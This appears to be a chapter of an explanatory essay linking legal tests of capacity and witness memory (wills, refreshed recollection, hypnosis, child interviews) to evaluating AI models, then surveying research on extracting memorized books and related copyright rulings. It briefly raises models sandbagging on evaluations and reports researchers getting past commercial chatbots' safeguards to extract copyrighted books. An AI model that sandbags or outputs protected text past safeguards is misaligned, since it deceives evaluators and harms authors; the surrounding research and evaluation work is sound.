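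He distinguished capacity from the further requirement that a testator know and approve the contents of the will. Capacity includes the ability to make choices, whereas knowledge and approval requires only the ability to understand and approve choices already made. A former legal secretary had read Mrs Simon the draft twice and then the typed version, which Mrs Simon also read herself. This helped to show that she knew what she was signing, but someone could understand and approve a document in this way without being able to decide what it should contain.

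American law isn't uniform on this point. The *Restatement (Third) of Property*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, requires a person making a will to be "capable of knowing" and understanding in general terms what property she has, who her natural heirs are and what the will does. It doesn't require her to remember these things without prompting.

### Help before a finding of incapacity

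The Mental Capacity Act goes further and presumes that people over 16 have capacity. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision in some way. Retaining the information for only a short time can be enough. English judges had allowed for some help before the Act. In a 2002 passage quoted in *Capacity for Litigation*, the Court of Appeal asked whether a person could understand the issues in a lawsuit after lawyers and other experts had properly explained them.

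Suppose a woman owns three houses but remembers only two when her solicitor asks what she has. The solicitor shows her the deeds. She recognizes the third house, remarks that the tenant is behind with the rent, and decides to leave it to the nephew she raised. A week later she has forgotten the conversation. She may fail the New York test, read literally, because she needed the deeds. Under the Act, the solicitor should show her the deeds before drawing any conclusion, and her forgetting the conversation wouldn't by itself count against her.

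Suppose the solicitor instead asks, "You'd like your nephew to have the third house, wouldn't you?" and she nods. Her nod is poor evidence of capacity under any of these tests, because the solicitor has supplied the decision.

The New York judges took the fact that Parish hadn't tried a dictionary as a sign that he couldn't read. Under the Act, a court would ask why nobody had given him one, and it might want evidence that someone had tried every practicable means of communication. Proof that Parish could decide wouldn't make the codicils valid, however, if his wife had put them together and he had merely agreed.

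### The test that governs English wills now

The Act came into force in 2007, and lawyers disagreed about whether it had replaced the older test for wills, from *Banks v Goodfellow*. Lewison didn't settle the question, because Mrs Simon had made her will before the Act came into force. In the High Court case *Walker v Badmin*, the judge had to choose between the two tests. Araba Taylor writes in *Testamentary Capacity* that this decision settled the law in favour of the older test. The law firm Mishcon de Reya still describes it as the entrenched test.

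In May 2025 the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended replacing it with the test in the Act (Foot Anstey, *The Draft Wills Bill*). In its initial response, the UK Government accepted that the law of wills was outdated and noted a proposed code of practice on assessing capacity. Its full response was due in May 2026. On 30 June a minister told Parliament that the government would reply "in due course" (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). On 18 November the law firm Macfarlanes reported that the government still hadn't replied (*The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays*, 2026).

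The change would affect more than memory. In *Banks v Goodfellow*, the trial judge told the jury that the person relying on the will had to prove capacity, whereas the Act starts by presuming it. The new test could also be stricter in one respect, because the Act requires a person to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision. A court might decide that these include a deadlock in a family company, which Lewison said Mrs Simon didn't need to consider.

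### What carries over to tests of AI

These judges were writing about people, so the comparison with AI is only an analogy. One useful principle is that the standard for competence depends on the act. The New York court quoted an English judge who called it a common error to assume that a person who answers a question rationally can make any kind of will. Whitehouse applied the same principle when he accepted that someone might manage a simple will but not a complex contract. Likewise, a model that answers questions about insurance law hasn't shown that it can decide claims. The principle doesn't establish how much help a test should allow for a particular decision.

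The difference between help with understanding and help that supplies the decision also applies to testing AI systems. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can decide insurance claims. The tester can give the model the policy and explain an ambiguous term, much as the nurse read Richardson his will. But if the tester asks, "Isn't this claim excluded by clause 9?", and the model agrees, the tester has done the hardest part of deciding the claim. The tester could check whether the model simply agrees with leading questions by asking the same question about a clause that clearly doesn't apply. If the model agrees again, its agreement is as uninformative as Parish's nods.

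The model needs to remember the policy if the company will have it work without access to the document. If the model can always look the policy up, failing to recite it is no more serious than Lewison's forgetting the dates of the kings and queens.

The distinction between capacity and undue influence is also useful for judging AI systems. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to look for problems in its answers, it changed many correct ones to wrong ones. This doesn't show that it was unable to answer the questions, since it had just done so. But anyone who relies on the model has to consider how easily a suggestion changes its answers, which an unaided test won't measure.

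Other parts of the law don't apply to testing AI models. The rules on wills protect a person's freedom to leave property as she likes, even unwisely, and a court that wrongly finds incapacity takes that freedom away. The Act's presumption of capacity serves the same purpose. A company testing a model for a job has no such reason to presume that the model can do the work. An evaluator may sensibly assume that a model has a dangerous capability until tests suggest otherwise, but does so to protect other people, not the model's freedom to choose.

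Courts also usually judge a will after the testator has died, so they rely on witnesses and documents. The New York judges read three volumes of testimony but couldn't question Parish. An AI tester can usually ask the same model the same question with and without the suggestion and compare the answers.

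## When does a prompted memory count as a witness's own?

A forgetful witness is easier to assess than Henry Parish was, because lawyers can prompt her in court and then question her about what she remembers. In American courts, the memory counts as hers if she can testify from it without the prompt in front of her. If her memory doesn't return, a lawyer may read the jury a record she made earlier, but only under stricter conditions.

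### A report the witness hadn't written

A Baltimore jury convicted Teretha McNeil Baker of murdering and robbing Gaither Martin. Most of the evidence against her came from what Martin told a police officer named Bolton before he died. As the appeal judge Moylan recounted in *Baker v. State* (1977), Martin said he had given three women a lift, and that a man then pulled him out of the car and the women kicked and beat him.

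Before going to the hospital, Bolton took Martin to the place where another officer, Hucke, was holding Baker. The defence wanted the jury to hear that Martin had said Baker wasn't one of his attackers. But when Baker's lawyer asked about the meeting, Bolton said he didn't know whom they had gone to see.

The lawyer asked Bolton to look at Hucke's report of the meeting. The trial judge refused to allow it because Bolton hadn't written the report. The lawyer explained that he didn't want Bolton to read it to the jury: "I want him to read it and see if it refreshes his recollection."

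The judge also had a better argument, that if Bolton had never known who the suspect was, reading a name someone else had written down couldn't make him remember her. In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, a prompt can make a memory accessible only if the memory is available. But Bolton had been at the meeting, and the obvious way to find out whether he had any memory of it was to show him the report. Moylan held that the judge's refusal to allow this had unfairly harmed Baker's defence and ordered a new trial.

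### Refreshing a witness's memory

Lawyers call the procedure refreshing recollection. It usually goes like this:

1. The witness tries to answer and says she can't remember.
2. The lawyer shows her something that might help, such as a report, and she reads it silently.
3. The lawyer takes it away and asks whether she now remembers.
4. If she does, she answers from memory.
5. The other side may inspect the report and question her about it.

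The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Guide to Evidence Section 612* (2026) allows a witness's memory to be refreshed when it "is exhausted", which makes the first step explicit. Michigan Courts' *Refreshing Recollection*, a guide for judges, recommends the third step.

Almost anything can serve as the prompt. Moylan's examples include a whiff of hickory smoke and a chocolate soda, and he quotes an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who would accept "even a past statement known to be false". The prompt doesn't have to be reliable, because the jury is supposed to rely on what the witness says afterwards, not on the prompt.

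She then has to swear that her memory has returned, but she could honestly mistake something she has just read for something she remembers. The fifth step is meant to guard against this. Rule 612 of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which govern trials in federal courts, lets the other side see the writing, question the witness about it and show the jury any part that relates to her testimony. If Bolton had read the report and said that he now remembered the meeting, the prosecutor could have asked where Martin was standing or what else he said. If Bolton could add nothing to the report, the jurors might reasonably have suspected that he was repeating it.

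Witnesses also read documents while preparing for trial. The committee that drafted Rule 612 wanted the other side to have the same rights over those documents. Its note, printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 612*, quotes the legal scholar Wigmore, who thought the risk of abuse "just as great" in both situations. A committee of the House of Representatives worried that lawyers would use these rights to search all of an opponent's papers, so the final rule lets the judge decide whether to grant them. If prosecutors in a criminal case withhold a document they have to produce, the judge must strike the witness's testimony or, if justice requires, declare a mistrial.

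### When the memory does not return

Suppose a shopkeeper writes down the number plate of a getaway car. At the trial a year later, she can't remember it even after looking at her note, so she can't testify to it from memory. Rule 803(5) may still allow a lawyer to read the note to the jury as a recorded recollection. The UNC School of Government, which publishes guidance on North Carolina law, describes this as a substitute for the witness's testimony when attempts to refresh her memory fail.

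| | Refreshed memory | Recorded memory |
|---|---|---|
| Does the memory return? | Yes | Not well enough for full and accurate testimony |
| What is the evidence? | What the witness says now | The record |
| Who can have made the record? | Anyone | The witness, or someone else if she adopted it while the matter was fresh in her mind |
| Must the record be accurate? | No | Yes |
| What does the jury receive? | Her testimony, and any relevant part of the writing that the other side introduces | A reading of the record, but not the document itself unless the other side offers it |

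Moylan thought the trial judge had confused the two procedures. Hucke's report could have served as Bolton's recorded recollection only if Bolton had read it at the time and could now say that he had known it was correct. But Baker's lawyer wanted to use the report only to prompt Bolton's memory, so neither condition applied.

The stricter conditions make sense because a lawyer can't test a note directly through cross-examination. If the shopkeeper misread a 3 as an 8, questions about her present memory won't reveal it. The other side can only ask how good the light was, how soon she wrote the note and whether she usually gets such things right.

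A witness's earlier statement can also become evidence if she contradicts it. The federal rules currently generally allow this only if she made the statement under penalty of perjury, for example at an earlier hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) has adopted an amendment, due to take effect on 1 December, that removes this condition. In Maryland, Byrnes (2000) held in *Michael Corbett, Sr. v. State of Maryland* that a witness who has really forgotten an event doesn't contradict her earlier account by saying so. A judge may therefore have to decide whether a witness has forgotten or is pretending, much as an evaluator has to decide whether a model that fails is sandbagging.

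### Leading questions

A lawyer can supply a memory without showing the witness anything. "Martin told you she wasn't one of them, didn't he?" is a leading question, while "What did Martin tell you?" isn't. An article from the State Bar of Michigan warns that leading questions can create a false memory. It quotes a definition of them as questions that suggest an answer so strongly that the witness is likely to give it "irrespective of an actual memory".

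Under Rule 611(c), lawyers normally shouldn't ask leading questions of witnesses they have called, but they usually may when cross-examining the other side's witnesses. Baker's lawyer was cross-examining Bolton, so he could have asked the leading version. One reason for allowing leading questions on cross-examination is that a witness is less likely to accept suggestions from an opponent. The drafting committee's note to the U.S. Code's *Rule 611* (2010) fits this explanation. Under the note, judges may forbid leading questions when the cross-examination is "in form only", such as when a party's own lawyer questions her after the other side has called her.

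The note also lists exceptions for children, adults who have trouble communicating and witnesses whose memory is exhausted. These witnesses may be unable to give useful evidence without leading questions, but a person who remembers little has little to check a suggestion against. The note leaves the trial judge to weigh the need against the risk. According to the note, appeal courts have almost never overturned a verdict over leading questions.

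### Memories after hypnosis

Hypnosis is an extreme case because it encourages people to remember while making them more open to suggestion. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), Vickie Rock was charged with manslaughter after her husband, Frank, died of a gunshot wound during a fight. She couldn't remember exactly how it had happened, so her lawyer suggested hypnosis. Bettye Back, a neuropsychologist, interviewed her for an hour and took notes, then hypnotized her twice and taped both sessions.

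Rock said nothing new under hypnosis, but afterwards she remembered that her thumb had been on the hammer of the gun, that her finger hadn't been on the trigger, and that the gun had gone off when her husband grabbed her arm. Because of these details, her lawyer had an expert examine the gun. The expert found that it could fire when hit, without anyone pulling the trigger.

The trial judge allowed Rock to describe only what she had told Back before the hypnosis. The jury convicted her, and Arkansas's highest court upheld the conviction, reasoning that memories recovered through hypnosis are always too unreliable. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a blanket ban on such testimony violated a defendant's right to testify, and sent the case back. It didn't decide whether the same applied to other witnesses.

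The majority accepted much of the scientific case against hypnosis. Hypnosis often has no effect on memory, and when it does have one, it most commonly increases both correct and incorrect memories.

| | Details reported | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hypnosis | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| After hypnosis | 30 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| New details only | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |

The witness now gives six more true details, which could help an investigator who can check them, but a jury that can't should give them much less weight than the earlier ones.

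The Court named three causes of error. Hypnotized people may give answers they think the hypnotist wants, and they tend to fill gaps from imagination. They also become very confident of both true and false memories, an effect known as memory hardening, which makes it harder for lawyers to expose the false ones in cross-examination. Chief Justice Rehnquist argued in his dissent that the majority couldn't rely on cross-examination as a safeguard while admitting that hypnosis weakens it.

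Some guidelines try to limit the risk by having a trained hypnotist, independent of the investigation, work alone in the room with the subject. They also call for a recording of every interview before, during and after the hypnosis. A recording can reveal leading questions, but it can't show whether the subject imagined a detail by herself.

The majority thought Rock's case stronger than most because the judge had found no leading questions in the hypnosis sessions, and the defect in the gun supported what she remembered. The defect is good evidence because her lawyer discovered it only after her memory had pointed to it, but it doesn't prove that the gun fired by itself that night. Part of the memory also predated the hypnosis, since one officer reported that Rock had already told him the gun went off when her husband hit her.

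### Open and suggestive questions in interviews

Police officers and social workers often need to question a child who is the only witness to abuse. Researchers have therefore studied how much help an interviewer can give before the answers become less reliable. The table shows the types of prompt that *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* describes, from interviews about a staged event. The last example is invented, and assumes that the child hasn't mentioned any pain.

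| Prompt | Example | What the interviewer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | "Tell me about that time." | Almost nothing |
| Cued invitation | "Tell me more about choosing the plaster." | Only something the child has already said |
| Direct question | "Which plaster did you choose?" | A particular detail to search for |
| Option-posing question | "Did you or your partner wear the bandage first?" | Two possible answers |
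| Suggestive question | "The bandage hurt, didn't it?" | The answer |

Interviewers in the study learned to follow a direct or option-posing question with an open one, such as "Tell me more about that." A child who has only picked one of two options will probably have little to add. The researchers counted suggestive questions as mistakes.

*Effects of the narrative elaboration technique and open-ended rapport* summarizes earlier findings that children's answers are consistently more accurate when they respond freely to open questions. However, young children volunteer little detail, so their answers may not be enough for a court to decide a case. Suggestive questions can make children's accounts less complete and less accurate, especially at age six or younger.

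Open questions get more accurate answers than specific ones, but this doesn't prove that specific questions distort memory. A child who chooses what to talk about will tend to choose what she remembers best, while a specific question may be about something she barely noticed. To separate this effect from any distortion, researchers would have to compare answers to both kinds of question about the same details.

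The most widely studied interview method comes from the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). According to *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases*, a review of the research, the NICHD protocol has ten phases. The interviewer first explains the purpose and ground rules, builds rapport and lets the child practise describing an event from memory. The child then recalls the incident freely. The interviewer asks focused questions only after that, about information the child hasn't mentioned, and follows each one with an open prompt.

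Researchers can compare a child's account with what happened if they staged the event, but they usually can't in real cases. *Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations* analysed 256 interviews with children aged two to six in cases of alleged abuse. The researchers could count how often an invitation led to information relevant to the case, but with no independent record of the alleged abuse, they couldn't tell how much of that information was true. All the cases had led to prosecutions, so children who said too little for a prosecution may be missing from the sample.

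Staged events have a different weakness, because choosing a plaster at school is less distressing than abuse. Both kinds of study are needed, since staged events can show which questions produce errors and field studies can show whether interviewers get useful answers from frightened children.

Interviews also affect later memory. In *Preserving the Past*, a study of children with intellectual disabilities, some children were interviewed one week after an event and again six months later, while others had only the later interview. The early interview improved their delayed memory, according to the paper's subtitle. This complicates studies that interview the same children repeatedly. In *Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval*, autistic children were interviewed after two weeks and again after two months, so any difference between the interviews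 could reflect the longer delay, practice in the first interview, or both.

### Questioning a model as a witness

Researchers have used language models as interviewers. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, for example, ChatGPT questioned children about a mock event. Neither the judges nor these psychologists treat the model as the witness, but doing so suggests a practical order for a test, which would start with an open question, follow up using only the model's own words, and give cues last.

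Suppose an evaluator wants to know what a model has stored about the sinking of a ferry, the *Marta*, in 1931. (The ferry and the results are invented.) She asks the model to say everything it knows, and it answers only that the *Marta* sank in Lake Vessen. She tries a cued invitation, "You mentioned Lake Vessen. Tell me more," and gets nothing new. She then adds a sentence from the accident report, "The *Marta* sank after striking a barge," and records the exact wording she used. The model replies that it now remembers the accident and gives four details.

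| Detail | In the cue? | True? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry struck a barge | Yes | Yes | Only that the model can repeat the cue |
| There was fog | No | Yes | Little, because fog is an easy guess for a collision |
| The captain was Ivar Lund | No | Yes | Probably a stored fact, because the name is hard to guess |
| Fourteen people died | No | No; nine did | The cue also brought out an error |

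The model's statement that it remembers is no evidence by itself that it does. The evaluator could give it a false cue in a separate session, for example that the *Marta* sank after its boiler exploded. If the model claims to remember this too, she can't infer anything from its confidence about what it has stored.

The record of prompts should include everything the model received before the question, such as the system prompt, earlier messages and any pages a search tool added. These are like the documents a witness reads before she testifies. If the name Ivar Lund was in one of them, the third detail would no longer suggest that the model had stored it.

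Removing the cue is harder with a model than with a witness. Bolton could have put down Hucke's report and kept whatever memories it had revived. A model's input still contains the sentence about the barge, so the model can copy it. Opening a new session removes the cue, but it also removes everything the model produced in response to it.

The evaluator could get closer to a refreshed memory by carrying over a detail that the model added itself. In a new session, she could say that the *Marta*'s captain was Ivar Lund and ask what caused the sinking, without repeating the sentence about the barge. The name doesn't reveal the answer. If the model now reliably answers that the ferry struck a barge, but doesn't when she leaves out the name or gives a different captain, it has probably stored the cause and needed help to recall it. This resembles the experiments on factual priming, in which related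 facts that a model produced itself helped it answer a question.

Interviewers have to ask a child for free recall before prompting her, because an early suggestion may alter everything she says later. This order matters for a model only within a session, unless the model has a memory that carries over to the next one.

An evaluator cannot cross-examine a model in quite the way a lawyer cross-examines a witness. A witness testifies under oath, and the jury can watch her explain how she knows something. If the evaluator asks the model how it knows the captain's name, the model generates more text, which may not describe how it produced the name. The evaluator can still ask for further details and look for contradictions, as a lawyer would, but she will usually learn more by changing the cue and running the test again.

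## Does a model contain a text that it repeats only when prompted?

The name of the *Marta*'s captain was good evidence of a stored fact because it was hard to guess, and fifty words of a novel are much harder. So a tester can supply the opening of a passage, though that would be far too strong a cue for a short answer, and still be fairly sure that an exact continuation came from the model's parameters. Researchers call this extraction. Copyright lawyers care about it because a model that can output a novel may count as a copy of it, even if the model does so only when someone supplies the first line.

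### Testing for a memorized passage

The usual test takes 100 tokens from the training data and gives the model the first 50. The model passes if its next 50 tokens match the original exactly. Testers traditionally make one attempt, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, showed that a single attempt can fail to reproduce a passage the model has memorized. In their example, Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right but ranked the correct 37th token second. It picked another token and got the rest wrong, although it would have finished the passage if it had picked the correct one. When the researchers let the model sample from its 40 most probable tokens, each attempt had a 16.2 per cent chance of reproducing the whole continuation, so a user would need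 about six attempts on average.

They therefore measure how likely a passage is to appear within a given number of attempts. As with the repeated attempts to find a bug, if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of producing the passage on each attempt, it has about a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 90 per cent chance in 230.

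The tester can calculate p without running all those attempts, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token. The model can compute these in one pass over the passage. The product shrinks quickly. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a 90 per cent probability has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting all of them right. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that don't write strictly from left to right, using the probability of each token at the step where the model fills it in.

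Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data. The traditional test extracted 1.3 per cent of them from a model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07 per cent from one with 12 billion. With sampling and enough attempts, the rates rose to 9.04 and 16.07 per cent. But the traditional test can also exaggerate what ordinary users would see. The smaller model needed more than 17 attempts per email before 1.3 per cent of the emails had an even chance of appearing.

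A model might also produce a passage it has never seen if it makes enough attempts. To check this, the researchers ran the test on 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset that Pythia hadn't seen. Even with 500,000 attempts at each email, only 0.3 per cent of the unseen emails had a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 per cent of the Enron emails. The comparison would be stronger if the two sets were more alike, since spam may be easier or harder to predict than business email.

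### Prompts shorter than the text

Extraction can fail even when a model has memorized a text, because a developer can train or instruct the model not to continue it. Another approach is to look for any prompt that produces the text, but this is too broad, since a prompt could contain the text and ask the model to repeat it.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, solve the second problem by limiting the length of the prompt. They divide the number of tokens in a text by the number in the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly. If the shortest such prompt for a 40-token text has 8 tokens, the ratio is 5. They count a text as memorized if the ratio is above 1. A prompt that contains the whole text is at least as long as the text, so it can't give a ratio above 1.

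These prompts come from a computer search and often look like nonsense, but even a short one could in principle carry a lot of information. Each token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 can convey almost 16 bits, while a model may need only 3 or 4 bits to identify each token of an ordinary sentence. A prompt could therefore be shorter than a sentence and still specify most of it.

The controls suggest that this didn't happen. The search never found a prompt shorter than the text for random strings of tokens, or for sentences from news articles published after the models' training. It did find shorter prompts for some sentences from Wikipedia and, with a Pythia model of 1.4 billion parameters, for almost half of a set of famous quotations.

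The test can err in both directions. A short request to count from 1 to 1,000 produces a long output, and so a high ratio, though the model only has to follow a rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside because they designed the test for creative works. The search may also miss the shortest prompt, so a low ratio doesn't show that the model hasn't stored the text. A high ratio can still reveal text that a model is withholding. When the researchers told a model not to give famous quotations, it refused an ordinary request for one, but the quotation they tested was almost as compressible as before.

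### Whole books in open models

Most early studies reported how much of a model's training data it had memorized on average. For a copyright claim, how much the model memorized from a particular book matters more. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 open models. At every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

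They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in 1,000 attempts on average. The table shows what share of each of two books the extracted passages cover at three higher thresholds. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, sued Meta, which makes the Llama models.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
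| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

Both models had trained on both books. Most models had memorized almost nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized an average of only about 0.6 per cent of passages across the collection of nearly 200,000 books from which these came, but it had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*.

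The length of the prompt also affects how much text can be extracted. The researchers could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token openings.

Longer openings might make the continuation easier to guess, so Cooper and colleagues repeated the test where memorization was impossible or unlikely. They tested Llama models on books published after the models' training, and tested Phi 4, which hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, on older books. These books are a closer comparison than spam and business email. The only passages they could extract were boilerplate, such as copyright notices, and widely copied quotations, including lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. For one 2025 novel, no other passage had a probability above 0.0000000000001 per cent, whatever the length of the opening.

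These tests show that a model has stored a book in pieces, but a user would have to supply half the book to get the other half. So Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first 14 characters of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, and had it continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time. It generated the 304-page book almost exactly, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

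The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the researchers' program gave it a little more help by inserting the next chapter number, which revealed almost nothing about the story. They describe the result as an extreme case, and this method didn't extract most of the books they tested.

### Books from commercial chatbots

Companies that run commercial chatbots add safeguards against repeating copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model no more than the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then repeatedly asked for more. To rule out chance matches, they counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

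Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 returned 70.3 per cent, both without the researchers trying to get past safeguards. The researchers had to get past safeguards in the other two models, after which Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8 per cent of the book and GPT-4.1 only 4 per cent.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score doesn't show that the rest of the book is missing from its parameters. The scores also can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each model and reported the run that returned the most text.

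*Harry Potter* was again unusual. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most runs returned 10 per cent of the book or less. Claude returned nearly all of two of them and of two older books that are out of copyright. Newer models have since replaced all four tested, and they may have memorized different books or have better safeguards.

### Three court rulings

If a court decides that a model is a copy of a book, it can do more than ban particular outputs. It might treat every download of the model as a distribution of the book, or order the model destroyed. Three courts considered related questions in 2025 and reached different results.

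| Case | What the prompts supplied | What came out | Did the court treat the model as holding a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich | Simple requests | Song lyrics, largely word for word | Yes |
| *Getty Images v Stability AI*, London | Not decided, because Getty dropped its claim about outputs | Not decided | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California | Prompts designed to bring out training data | No more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books | No; the ruling was about whether training was fair use |

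GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025) reports that nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the hearing focused on whether the models had memorized them. *Munich AI ruling in summary* (SUISA, 2025) says that very simple prompts could produce complete lyrics. A request such as "What are the words of 'Männer'?" names the song but contains none of its text, so it is much closer to free recall than a test that supplies half the passage.

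*GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court held the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The court counted both the storage and the output as reproduction. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, writes that the court accepted that this covers assembling a training dataset, but not the training itself. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, the court excluded training because the models kept the lyrics permanently, which goes beyond temporary copying for analysis.

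Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any training had taken place in the UK. Getty said it dropped its claim about outputs because Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question. The court therefore never decided whether the generated images were copies.

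Getty still argued that Stability was dealing in an "infringing copy" by making the model available in the UK. It didn't claim that the model contained its photographs, as Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* points out, but argued that it was enough that making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. The judge, Joanna Smith, disagreed. She held that "an infringing copy must be a copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025) and found that Stable Diffusion didn't store Getty's works.

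Kadrey and other authors sued Meta in California for training Llama on their books. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence in the case. Meta's tests had produced no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts intended to make Llama repeat its training data. Ahmed and colleagues discuss this judgment and another US judgment on training language models, which involved Anthropic, and note that neither group of authors had compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books.

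Later results show how much such evidence depends on the book and the test. Cooper and colleagues extracted less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim* from any model at the thresholds in the table above. But they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another of the plaintiffs. This doesn't contradict the judge's finding, because their test checks only 50 tokens (about 38 words) at a time. A model can store most of a book in short pieces and still be unable to output a long passage.

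### Why the courts disagree

The courts applied different laws. The Munich court had to decide whether storing lyrics in a model's parameters is reproduction under German law. Smith had to interpret a British law on dealing in infringing copies, and Chhabria had to decide whether training was fair use. None of these rulings settles the question in either of the other cases.

The kind of work probably mattered too. Popular lyrics are short and appear on many websites, and Hayes and colleagues found that models are more likely to repeat text that occurs often in their training data. A stock photograph or a less famous novel may appear only a few times.

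The evidence in the two cases differed most on memorization. GEMA showed the Munich court the lyrics that the model had produced. Smith found that Stable Diffusion stored no copies, but Getty hadn't tried to prove otherwise, so the finding is weak evidence about what other models contain. According to a summary of the ruling by the law firm Mills & Reeve, a model might produce images nearly identical to those it trained on without storing them. For a long text, it is hard to separate producing the text from storing it. If a prompt contains 14 characters of *Harry Potter* and the model outputs the rest without looking it up, the information about the rest must be in its parameters. A judge can still decide that information in this form isn't a "copy" under a particular law.

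Higher courts may change the results. OpenAI's case is pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that reasonable lawyers could disagree about how to interpret the law. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. In the United States, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled on 29 September 2026 that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal search service on Thomson Reuters' material. That case was about training, not whether a model had memorized a text.

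### The New York Times and the number of attempts

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of GPT-4 continuing the newspaper's articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the *Times* had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had put parts of the articles in its prompts. The newspaper's lawyer said the *Times* had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

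Even if OpenAI was right about the number of attempts, the model could have stored the articles. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage from an article once in 20,000 attempts, the probability is 0.005 per cent, which is billions of times higher than those Cooper and colleagues found for passages from the unseen novel. The passage is therefore probably in the parameters, even though someone who tries once will almost certainly not see it.

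The number of attempts matters more for deciding who is responsible for the output. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts produce copyrighted text, and weaker if a user, such as a plaintiff's lawyer, runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get it. The Munich court reasoned similarly. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court held OpenAI responsible, rather than its users, partly because the prompts were simple.

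Even a passage that a model rarely reproduces can reach many users. If a million people each gave a model the opening of a passage once, and it continued the passage correctly 0.1 per cent of the time, about 1,000 of them would receive the passage.

### Reciting a text and understanding it

If a model can recite a novel, it can reproduce that text under the conditions of the test, but this is little evidence of whether it understands the story. By Cooper and colleagues' measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized about 49.1 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, have memorized 3.9 and 5.8 per cent. The difference more likely reflects how often the text appeared in each model's training data and how the developers trained the models than a roughly tenfold difference in understanding.

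Models also memorize text that has almost nothing in it to understand, such as the phone numbers that Hayes and colleagues extracted.

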